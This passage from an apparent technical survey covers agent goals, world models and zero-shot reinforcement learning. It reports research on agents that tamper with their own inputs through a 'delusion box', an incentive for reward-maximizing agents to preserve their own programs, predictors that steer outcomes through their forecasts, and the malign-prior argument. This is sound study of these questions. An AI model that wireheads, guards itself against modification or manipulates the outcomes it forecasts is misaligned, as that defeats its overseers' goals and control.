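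The theorem also works in only one direction, from a capable agent to a predictor. As Richens and colleagues note, an accurate model contains enough information to find a good policy for any well-defined goal, but the search can be impractical, as it is for the door with 60 switches. An agent with an accurate model and a poor planner might fail most of its goals, and the extraction procedure could then miss information in its model. So although general competence requires the information in a world model, the theorem doesn't imply that a system with this information must also choose actions.

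## Changing the goal of an idealized agent

The robot at the sticky door could take a new goal with every question. AIXI has no input for goals and always pursues reward, so a designer who wants it to pursue something else has to edit its equation. The edit looks trivial. Any rule $u$ that assigns a number, called a utility, to a whole history can take the place of the bracket $[r_t+\dots+r_m]$:

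$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\dots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,u(a_1e_1\dots a_me_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The last sum, the predictor, is the same as before. Suppose the agent in the two-world example now has the goal of seeing as many zeros as possible. It still gives world B a probability of 0.4 and still starts with the risky action, which yields an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 zeros. But it repeats that action after a 0, whereas the reward-seeking agent would switch to the safe one.

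### Utilities over endless histories

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) shows when a utility function can legitimately replace rewards for an agent with no last cycle. Percepts no longer need to include rewards, and the utility may depend on anything in the history, including the agent's own actions. The main condition is continuity: histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Discounted reward meets this condition because rewards in the distant future add little to the total.

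Wyeth and Hutter find that an optimal policy always exists when the utility function is continuous. Without continuity, there may be none. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ gives a utility of $1-1/t$. Pressing one step later is always better, but never pressing gives a utility of 0.

### Four agents with the same predictor

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents that, like AIXI, have a prior over computable environments and plan by expectimax. The agents differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future steps.

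| Agent | Utility after each step | Which steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations first meet a set condition, otherwise 0 | All steps, each with half the weight of the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest input correctly, otherwise 0 | All steps up to a fixed horizon, equally |
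| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of the history | One step, a fixed distance ahead |

The knowledge-seeking agent prefers improbable histories because they rule out more of the environments it had considered possible.

Ring and Orseau then gave the agents access to a "delusion box", which represents any means of changing one's own inputs, such as tampering with the hardware that delivers reward. With each action, the agent sends the box a program, which the box applies to the environment's output before the agent receives it. Ring and Orseau offer arguments more than full proofs, and they assume that the agent has explored enough to believe that the box probably exists. AIXI might stop exploring before then.

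The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show it a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists with probability $p$, this gives an expected reward of at least $p$ per step. Leaving the box alone gives at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward the agent could otherwise expect. The agent therefore uses the box once $p$ exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds if $\bar r$ is 0.5.

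The goal-seeking agent needs even less confidence to choose the box. Suppose three particular observations would meet its condition, and obtaining them without the box takes ten steps. Because the weight halves with each step, faking the observations with the box is worth at least $p/8$, and obtaining them without it is worth 1/1024. The box is therefore the better choice whenever $p$ exceeds 1/128.

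Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. If it programmed the box to output zeros, it could predict the output, so the history would become no less probable. Ten fair coin tosses from the environment would instead divide the history's probability by about 1,000. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best suited to a world with many opportunities for self-deception. That recommendation is hard to accept for most purposes, since a designer usually wants an agent to do more than learn, and by this measure even watching coin tosses forever counts as gaining knowledge.

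### An agent that seeks accurate predictions

The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box. A universal predictor makes more errors in a complex environment than in a simple one, so an agent whose goal is to predict correctly has a reason to simplify its percepts. It programs the box to output a predictable sequence, such as all zeros, and from then on predicts every percept correctly. The reinforcement-learning agent could change only its reward, but the prediction-seeking agent has to block out the whole environment.

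The agent behaves this way even without a delusion box. Suppose it can spend ten steps either in a room where someone tosses a fair coin at every step or in a room where the light is always off. It chooses the second room because it expects to make ten correct predictions there and only five in the first.

Solomonoff's predictor has no such preference, although it is just as accurate. It does not choose between rooms, and an error bound is a fact about its performance that plays no part in its calculations. The trouble starts when a planner uses accuracy to rank actions. (A predictor without a planner may still influence what it predicts, which is a separate problem for a later section.)

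Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can overwrite an agent's program. In a simplified case, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves like an agent whose only goal is to keep its own program intact, because the box provides maximum reward for as long as the program stays intact. The prediction-seeking agent has to watch for threats if it is to survive, but watching brings in percepts that it may fail to predict.

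### The orthogonality thesis

Constructions like these support the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A very intelligent agent could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

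Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns only what is logically possible, so giving an agent a chosen goal may still be hard.

Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of manageable complexity that does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. His argument begins with AIXI:

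1. Any measurable goal can be paired with a signal that rewards its achievement.
2. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal it receives, better than any other agent could.
3. So, in theory, a highly intelligent agent exists for every measurable goal.

To get from AIXI to physically possible agents, Armstrong imagines a designer with unlimited resources and some goal G who tries to build such an agent to pursue G. Anyone who denies the thesis for G has to say that this designer must fail. They also have to say that a human society would fail after a million years of well-funded effort, a claim Armstrong considers extraordinarily strong.

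Step 2 overstates AIXI's ability, since Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can make it perform badly at almost anything. This matters little, because the thesis requires only that some capable agent exists for each goal. Step 1 is weaker. An agent that maximizes a reward signal has the signal as its goal, and with a delusion box it would obtain the signal without achieving G. Writing G directly into the utility function avoids this problem, but someone must then be able to express G in terms the agent can evaluate. Armstrong mentions in a footnote that measuring a goal raises subtle problems of this kind, but sets them aside.

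Müller and Cannon (2021) object instead to using the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI threatens human existence. They accept that instrumental intelligence, the kind Bostrom describes, might go with any goal. But they think the case for superintelligence relies on a broader notion of general intelligence, so the two premises cannot be combined. Their objection does not affect the thesis as applied to AIXI, whose intelligence is purely instrumental.

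### Beliefs and desires

The thesis resembles a view of human motivation that goes back to David Hume. Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* states this view as two claims. The first is that action requires only a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from another desire. AIXI fits both claims by construction, since percepts change the weights in ξ but not the utility function.

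Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could survive even if, contrary to Hume, some beliefs motivate by themselves. An opponent of Hume might object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and then want it. Bostrom answers that the agent might have other desires strong enough to override such beliefs, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

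The philosopher David Lewis put one version of the opposing view to a formal test in *Desire as Belief* (1988). According to this version, a rational agent desires something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. Let $P$ measure belief and $V$ desire, both between 0 and 1, and for any proposition $A$ let $Å$ be the proposition that $A$ is good. Then

$$V(A)=P(Å).$$

If this were true, an agent with a complete set of beliefs would need no separate goal. Lewis argued that it conflicts with Bayes' rule. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) presents his original proof and a simpler one from 1996.

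Let $A$ be the proposition that a town will build a bridge. The simpler proof assumes that $V(A)$, the desirability of $A$, does not change when the agent becomes certain of $A$. By the equation, $P(Å)$ must then stay the same too, so whether the bridge is good must be independent of whether the town builds it.

New evidence can easily destroy this independence. Suppose the two propositions start out independent, each with probability 1/2, so there are four equally likely cases. The agent then learns that at least one of the propositions is true, which rules out one case. The bridge is good in two of the remaining three cases, so $P(Å)=2/3$. The town builds the bridge in two of the three cases, but the bridge is good in only one of those two, so $P(Å\mid A)=1/2$. The agent therefore can't keep the two probabilities equal if it updates on this evidence by Bayes' rule.

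*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) replies that the proof's assumption about certainty is false. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which $V(A)$ measures how welcome the news of $A$ would be, and news that an agent already has is worth nothing. If winning a prize is 100 units better than not winning, news of a win is worth 90 to someone who had a 10% chance and 10 to someone who had a 90% chance. Learning $A$ therefore changes $V(A)$, so the contradiction no longer follows.

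The reply does not rescue the simple equation, because the same article gives a separate counterexample to every version with only two levels of goodness. Broome's *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) makes a better proposal, that a rational agent desires things according to their expected goodness. If the bridge is equally likely to have a goodness of 2 or 10, the agent should desire it to degree 6. Broome holds that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept the proposal, and that it is consistent with decision theory. Hájek and Pettit avoid the problem in another way, by letting the content of $Å$ change with the agent's state of mind. Lewis had foreseen this response and thought it too easy to count as a victory.

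Lewis's proof is therefore weak support for the orthogonality thesis, but the argument from AIXI does not depend on it. Calculating expected goodness requires a number for how good each outcome is, and ξ contains no such numbers. Two hypotheses that predict the same percepts and disagree only about what is good keep the same relative weights forever. Experience can favour one of them only if someone has already decided which percepts count as signs of goodness.

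### Goals about the world

Most goals people care about concern the state of the world, and percepts are only evidence of that state. A designer might therefore want to define the utility over states. But the hypotheses in ξ do not share a common list of states, because each is a program with its own internal variables. One program might represent the temperature of a room as a single number, another might represent it as a pattern across billions of particles, and a third might predict the same thermometer readings without representing temperature at all.

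de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. Suppose the agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer has a definite meaning. AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal refers only to rewards, and the format of its percepts never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since reward is only a proxy for the changes that designers want, and the agent may manipulate it.

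De Blanc proposes translating the goal by finding a mapping between the old and new states that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. In his example, an agent believes its corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five. A computer search mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The translated goal is still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

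The right translation is less obvious for other goals. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four positions, the same mapping would give the fourth of the five positions a utility of 1 and the third a utility of about 0.5. The agent could not learn from its experience that this translation is right. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. AIXI would also need a translation for each of the infinitely many programs in ξ.

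### Utilities computed from a learned model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) starts from a description of what the designer cares about. The agent first learns a model of its environment, and a matching procedure then looks for the part of the model that fits the description. If the description is "John Smith is healthy", the procedure would have to find the model's variables for John Smith and his health. Hibbard's agent uses the single most probable model instead of a mixture, so the procedure needs to find only one match at a time.

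He illustrates this with an environment of three hidden on-off variables, two of which the agent's sensors normally report. The agent earns a utility of 1 whenever one part of its action matches the third variable. It can also override its sensors, which gives it a delusion box. The third variable always equals the value that one of the reported variables had a step earlier, so an agent with working sensors can match it every time. That reported variable changes unpredictably in 1% of steps. If the agent overrides its sensors for one step, its chance of a match at the next step falls to 99%, and overriding them for longer lowers it further, so the agent doesn't use the delusion box.

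*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that a utility over the environment's inner state gives an agent no incentive to deceive itself in this direct way, while a utility based on reward gives it a strong incentive to do so. However, Hibbard demonstrates this by example, and the protection depends on the agent remaining uncertain about its environment. Once the agent has fully learned a deterministic environment, its utility gives it no reason to keep observing.

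The matching procedure also needs assumptions that the predictor cannot supply. In Hibbard's example, the description is "the variable that the sensors do not report", which fails if the learned model has no such variable or has two. Hibbard distinguishes three situations by how much the designer knows about the environment. If the designer knows it completely, as in chess, the utility can refer to known states. If the designer knows something about it, as with the physical world, descriptions may work. If the designer knows nothing about it, a model-based utility is impossible. Hibbard argues that reward does not solve this last case, because the designer must already know a great deal about any environment whose rewards accurately indicate what the agent should do.

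### Histories that end

Some programs in ξ stop producing percepts, which leaves part of the probability unassigned. Many authors treat this missing probability as a chance that the agent dies. Under this interpretation, a utility function over percepts has to assign values to finite histories as well as infinite ones.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the stakes with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. If nothing counts after the end, always choosing action 1 is better, with a value of 1 compared with 2/3 for always choosing action 2.

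They argue that it is just as natural to read the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent could then assume the worst continuation that its percepts allow. In the perilous environment the lowest possible reward is 1, so the agent counts a reward of at least 1 for every step after the predictions stop. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so it is the better policy. Both calculations use the same probabilities and rewards.

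In AIXI with ordinary rewards, death and the worst continuation have the same value if the lowest reward is 0, so the choice between them is easy to overlook. Their values can differ when the utility changes. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the perilous environment would normally leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but if death counts as 0, always choosing action 1 is now worth −1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. Assuming the worst continuation makes values easier to approximate under certain conditions, but they do not think that ignorance alone justifies pessimism.

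### What a new goal requires

Goals therefore differ in how much a designer must add to ξ before the planner can use them.

| New goal | What the designer must add |
|---|---|
| Accurate predictions, or improbable histories | Only a formula, because ξ supplies the probabilities |
| A reward signal or a pattern of percepts | A rule for scoring percepts |
| A condition of the world | A way to recognize that condition in every hypothesis |
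| Whatever is good | A standard of goodness |

All four goals also require a decision about how to treat histories that end. Expectimax can pursue any continuous version of the goals in the first two rows without changing ξ. The other two goals require information that prediction does not provide, however accurate it is.

Even if its goal can be changed without changing ξ, an agent may pursue the new goal poorly, because ξ's predictions are based on what happened when the agent pursued its old goal. AIXI can at least make Bayesian predictions about actions it has never tried, whereas a trained system may have learned nothing useful about them.

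## Changing the goal of an agent whose model was learned

AIXI's mixture predicts every part of every percept, whether or not the current goal depends on it. A trained agent's model captures only what its data and training objective led it to learn, so whether the model can be used for a new goal depends on how it was trained.

### Latent learning in rats

Animals can learn about a place before they have any goal there. The psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik showed this in 1930 with three groups of rats in a maze. A textbook figure from Macmillan plots the rats' daily errors. Rats that found food at the end of the maze from the first day made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found food kept making many. The third group found food only from day 11 on. Their errors fell sharply on day 12, the first day they could have expected it.

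If these rats had started learning the maze only when the food appeared, their errors should have fallen gradually, as in the first group. Tolman concluded that they had already formed a "cognitive map" of the maze. He called this latent learning because it did not show until the rats had a reason to use what they had learned.

The rats had evidently learned something they could reuse, but the experiment does not show what form that knowledge took. Tolman's view is also disputed. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later readers distort Tolman's 1948 article on cognitive maps when they treat it as an early theory of internal representations.

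### Exploring before the goal is known

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, formalized the third group's situation. The environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each episode lasts $H$ steps. In the exploration phase, the agent acts without receiving any reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act, but it receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 and must use its records to find a policy whose value is within about ε of the best.

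The algorithm explores by setting itself temporary goals. For each state and each step of the episode, it creates a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning method to find policies that get there. It then runs policies drawn at random from this collection and counts how often each action led to each state. These frequencies become the transition probabilities of a model, which any standard planner can use.

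Jin and colleagues prove that about $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to learn a model that gives every policy nearly the right value under every reward function. A designer can then change the goal any number of times without collecting more data.

The guarantee leaves out states that the agent can hardly ever reach. If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, the agent cannot learn much about it, but a reward of at most 1 there adds almost nothing to any policy's value. This reasoning doesn't apply to a goal that assigns an enormous loss to a rare accident. A designer could rescale such a goal to fit between 0 and 1, but would then need a much smaller ε and far more episodes.

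### The price of serving every goal

Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can serve all rewards with fewer than about $S^2AH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. A single reward known in advance takes only about $SAH^2/\varepsilon^2$, so covering every goal costs roughly $S$ times as much. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the extra cost disappears if the possible goals are few enough and do not depend on the data. For small ε, and again ignoring logarithmic factors, these numbers of episodes are sufficient:

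| Rewards the agent may have to pursue | Episodes of exploration |
|---|---|
| One, known before exploring | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| A limited number, fixed in advance but hidden from the agent | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Any number of any kind | $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ |

Here "limited" means that the number of rewards grows no faster than some power of $S$, $A$ and $H$.

An example shows where the factor $S$ comes from. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms with about equal probability, and the agent's estimate of each room's probability is off by 0.002, too high for half of the rooms and too low for the rest. If a goal fixed in advance gives a reward of 1 in each of 50 rooms, the errors mostly cancel, and the predicted value is typically off by about 0.01. But if someone chooses the goal afterwards and picks the 50 overestimated rooms, the errors add up to 0.1. For this worst case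 to be as accurate as the typical one, the errors must be a tenth as large. Errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this takes 100 times as many episodes, a factor equal to the number of rooms.

*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that if the agent must also estimate $N$ rewards from its data, a factor of $\log N$ in the amount of data is unavoidable, and attributes this factor to the need to estimate all the rewards at once. The factor grows slowly, so a million goals require only about twice as much data as a thousand.

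These bounds are useful only if the number of states is manageable. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites an algorithm for environments that can be suitably described by $d$ features. The amount of exploration it needs grows with $d^3$ instead of the number of states, so it may be practical even in a very large environment if a few features describe that environment.

### Right about one reward and wrong about the rest

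In practice, designers usually train an agent for one reward. They may train its model to predict only what matters to that reward, which can make the model unusable for a different reward.

An agent is in a hall with two doors. The left door leads over two blue tiles to an exit, and the right door leads over one red tile to the same exit. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The left door is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$ because the agent reaches the exit on its third step, and the right door is worth 0.9.

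Now suppose the agent's model predicts the length of each path correctly but predicts that every tile is red. The model still gives both doors the correct values, so a planner correctly chooses the right-hand door. If the designer adds a reward of 0.2 for every blue tile, the true value of the left door becomes 0.81 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.9) = 1.19. But the model predicts no blue tiles, so the planner still calculates 0.81 for the left door and wrongly chooses the right-hand one, even though it has the new reward function and searches perfectly.

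Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe such models with the Bellman update, the basic step in calculating values:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\bigr].$$

The update takes a function $v$ that assigns a value to every state. For each state $s$, it calculates the expected reward from the policy's next action $a$ plus the discounted value of the state $s'$ that follows. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. The all-red model is value equivalent to the real maze for functions that ignore colour, but not for functions that depend on it.

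Adding more policies and functions leaves fewer models that satisfy the condition. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a model has 2,000 transition probabilities. If its updates must be right for every action, ten independent functions still leave up to 1,000 degrees of freedom, while 20 leave only the true model. A model can therefore be more or less neutral between goals, and training on more varied values can make it more neutral.

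Grimm and colleagues see the freedom to ignore details as an advantage. In their experiments on simple navigation, catching and balancing tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were small. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise notes that conventional training may use a model's capacity on irrelevant parts of the environment. But a detail that is irrelevant to one goal, such as the colour of the floor, may become essential when the goal changes.

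### What MuZero's model learned

MuZero is the best-known system of this kind. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), its model takes past observations and a sequence of possible actions, and outputs a reward, a value and move probabilities, but not future observations. An engineer with a new goal would have to compute the new reward from MuZero's internal state, which may lack the necessary information.

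In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well MuZero's learned model predicts reward when the goal stays the same. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. The predictions for the agents' own behaviour were nearly exact over a few steps but got worse over longer periods.

They then measured the model's error on every possible sequence of eight actions in the balancing task and four actions in the other two. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the balancing and landing tasks, models from early in training also gave inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents learned later. With such a model, a planner may consider a better policy and still not choose it.

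To see how this affects planning, He and colleagues ran a tree search that gave all actions equal priority and evaluated positions by simulating random actions in the model. The search failed completely in the landing task and Breakout, and in the balancing task it had some success, but much less than the same search with the real dynamics. The learned model worked better when MuZero's policy network guided the search. In the balancing task, they confirmed that this guidance reduced the model's errors, because it kept the search close to familiar actions.

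Changing the goal would probably make matters worse. The best plans for the new goal might use actions the agent rarely took, while the policy network would keep directing the search towards actions that suited the old goal. He et al. did not test this, and they warn against extending their results to models with other training objectives. They suggest that models trained to reconstruct observations might generalize better when data is scarce.

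### Objective mismatch

Training a model to predict states or observations avoids building one reward into it, but does not ensure good plans. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem "objective mismatch". Engineers train the model to predict accurately and then use it to maximize reward, but improving either prediction accuracy or reward does not always improve the other.

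Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for a balancing task and 2,400 for a simulated running robot. On data that covered the whole range of states and actions, a model's accuracy had no clear relationship to the reward from planning with it. They then took a balancing model that led to a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the reward without reducing accuracy. The reward fell to 98, even though the model scored slightly better on the standard measure of accuracy. This can happen because the measure averages over thousands of predictions, so an error at one critical moment can ruin a plan but hardly affect the score.

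An agent learning one task collects most of its data along the paths to that task's goal, so its model may be accurate only there. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls this limitation tolerable for a single task but critical when the environment changes. A new goal can cause a similar problem because it sends the agent to places it previously had no reason to visit.

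*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the proposed solutions, several of which tie the model more closely to the agent's current goal. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near the best known trajectory, which helped when there was little data. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) trained the model and the policy together, so that improving either one raises a lower bound on the expected return. Both methods can help with the chosen reward, but neither is designed to preserve information that only a different reward would need.

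### How a planner exploits model errors

Planning also makes a model's errors more harmful because it selects for overestimates. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans. The model correctly predicts a value of 0.5 for 999 of them but predicts 1 for the last, which is really worth 0. Its average error is 0.001, yet the planner picks the one plan that the model gets wrong. A more thorough search is more likely to find such a plan.

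*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) examines planners that repeatedly adjust their actions in whatever direction raises the predicted score. The models typically learn from expert behaviour, but nothing keeps the planner close to that behaviour, so it often settles on action sequences unlike any in the data. On these sequences the model makes large errors that accumulate from step to step. The paper proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and training the model further on the results. This makes the model more accurate on the plans that came up during the extra training, but a different goal may lead to plans that did not.

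*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measured how often two common planners produce "adversarial plans", which exploit errors in the model. In three comparisons using publicly released world models, this happened in 52%, 16% and 7% of cases. Restricting the size of the actions lowered the first rate to 37% and the third to 1%, but left the second at 16%. The article also describes an earlier case in which further planning kept the predicted return high while the real return fell.

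*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another under the model but lower in the real environment. It proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to compare. It also defines a weaker form of exploitation and derives a "safe horizon", a planning distance within which an agent can avoid it.

This result is compatible with reward-free exploration because a wrong ranking can be nearly harmless. If a model predicts every policy's value to within ε, it can rank two policies in the wrong order only if their real values differ by less than 2ε. Exploitation of the model's errors does serious damage when those errors are large for policies the planner may choose, so the range of the training data matters a great deal.

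### Successor features

Zero-shot reinforcement learning changes an agent's goal more directly. The agent trains without a fixed reward and must pursue any reward it is then given, without further interaction with the environment. Many zero-shot methods use successor features, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017.

A designer first chooses features φ that describe each state with a few numbers. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the successor features of a policy π as

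$$\Phi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\phi(s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s,a,\pi\Bigr].$$

The successor features $\Phi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features with weights $w$, the value of the action is the same weighted sum of its successor features, $\Phi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$.

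In the maze, the features could be whether the agent is at the exit and whether it is on a blue tile. For a policy that always walks on to the exit, the two doors compare as follows:

| Door | Exit | Blue tiles | Value with exit reward only | Value with 0.2 added per blue tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 1.19 |
| Right | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Changing the goal changes only the weights, and the agent immediately switches from the right door to the left.

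However, the table's values hold only if the agent keeps walking to the exit. Under the new reward, it could do better by pacing between the two blue tiles forever, for a return of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The old policy's successor features contain no information about the return from pacing. An agent with universal successor features addresses this problem by learning a family of policies, each labelled with a goal vector $z$ and trained to choose the action with the highest $\Phi(s,a,z)\cdot z$. Given a new reward, the agent selects the policy whose label matches the reward's weights.

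The choice of features still limits the possible goals. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes that the optimality guarantee covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. In the maze, no weights on exits and blue tiles can express a reward for red tiles.

### Forward-backward representations

Forward-backward representations avoid choosing features in advance by predicting which states the agent will visit. The successor measure of a policy gives the discounted expected number of visits to each state. If the agent takes the left door and walks to the exit, the measure is 1 for the first blue tile, 0.9 for the second and 0.81 for the exit. Multiplying each number by the reward at that state and adding the results gives the policy's value for any reward that depends only on states.

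A table of these numbers for every policy would be far too large, so the method trains two neural networks to approximate it. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ summarizes where taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads under the policy labelled $z$. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the backward network $B(s')$ as a summary of the possible routes to state $s'$. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how often the agent will visit $s'$, relative to how common that state is in the data.

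*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes how the agent then handles a new reward $r$. It calculates a goal vector and uses it to choose actions:

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}[r(s)B(s)],\qquad \pi(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r.$$

The first formula averages the backward summaries of sampled states, weighting each summary by its state's reward. The second gives the best next action without searching further ahead. As in Self-AIXI, most of the planning happens during training, but here it covers a whole family of goals.

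*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that this representation can in theory express any reward function. In practice, the goal vector has a limited length. If an environment has 20 states and the vector has five components, the first formula compresses 20 rewards into five numbers. Many different goals then have the same vector, so the agent behaves identically for all of them.

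The data also limits these methods. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that learning from a fixed set of records can cause errors when the agent considers actions outside those records. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) adds a step that searches the learned family of policies for one better suited to the new task, because the formula may not select the best one. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends the approach to goals that are not sums of rewards, such as spending equal time in every room. The benefit of another visit then depends on how the agent has divided its time so far.

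### What makes a model neutral between goals

A model can serve two goals equally well only if its training preserved the facts each goal depends on and its data covered the actions each goal calls for. An agent that walked through both corridors cannot plan reliably for blue tiles if it discarded the colours because its training rewarded only correct exit values. Nor can an agent that learned to predict every colour it saw but never opened the left door.

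The model must also be large enough to represent everything it should retain. Otherwise, training will discard some information, and training for one reward will discard whatever is irrelevant to that reward. Training the model to predict all observations does not favour one reward, but it may use capacity on details that no likely goal requires.

Designers often don't need a model that is completely neutral between goals. Li and colleagues' bounds suggest that if designers can list the likely goals before training, preparing for all of them need not take much more exploration than preparing for one. The training objective can then include values for each goal. A goal outside the list may still work, but designers would need to test it in the real environment, because testing it inside the model cannot reveal the model's errors.

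The third group of rats met these conditions unusually well. For ten days, they had no food to draw them towards one route, so they could learn about the whole maze. Rats fed from the first day made fewer and fewer wrong turns, so they saw less of the maze off the route to the food. Macmillan's figure does not show what would have happened if the food had moved, but the same reasoning suggests that the third group would have been better prepared.

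Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, a designer who replaces the goal of a particular trained agent needs the agent's model to still be accurate in the situations the new goal leads it into.

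## Planning that arises inside a predictor

Much of what a predictor has to predict results from planning, so it may compute plans even if nobody trained it to act and it has no goal to change.

### Modelling plans, searching for answers and steering

Suppose a predictor forecasts the next move in a chess game between two people. If White has been preparing an attack, the predictor may represent White's plan and predict moves that serve it. In that case the predictor is modelling a planner, and the aim of the plan belongs to White.

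The predictor may also follow several lines of play to work out which move a strong player would choose. This search has its own goal of forecasting the move correctly.

Finally, if the players can read the forecast, the predictor may steer the game by choosing a forecast for its effects. It might predict an exchange of queens because announcing that prediction makes the exchange more likely, and the simpler game that follows is easier to predict.

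Sealing the forecast until the game is over would distinguish steering from the other two. A predictor that models White's plan or searches for the best move would write the same forecast, because its calculation doesn't depend on anyone reading it, but a steering predictor would lose its reason to name the exchange. Only steering makes the predictor an agent with preferences about what happens, because only then does it rank outcomes in the world and choose its output accordingly. Its forecasts are then its actions, as they were for Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent.

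### The malign-prior argument

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't steer, since its formula only adds up the weights of programs. But in 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some of those programs may contain reasoners who do. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a fuller version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The prior weighs a program by its length and ignores how long it runs.
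2. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
3. Some of these beings want to influence other universes, and realize that someone there may use the prior to make important decisions.
4. They can simulate such a decision-maker and copy the data that the decision-maker sees into a part of their own universe that a short program could read out.
5. The resulting program may be shorter than any program that predicts the same data honestly.
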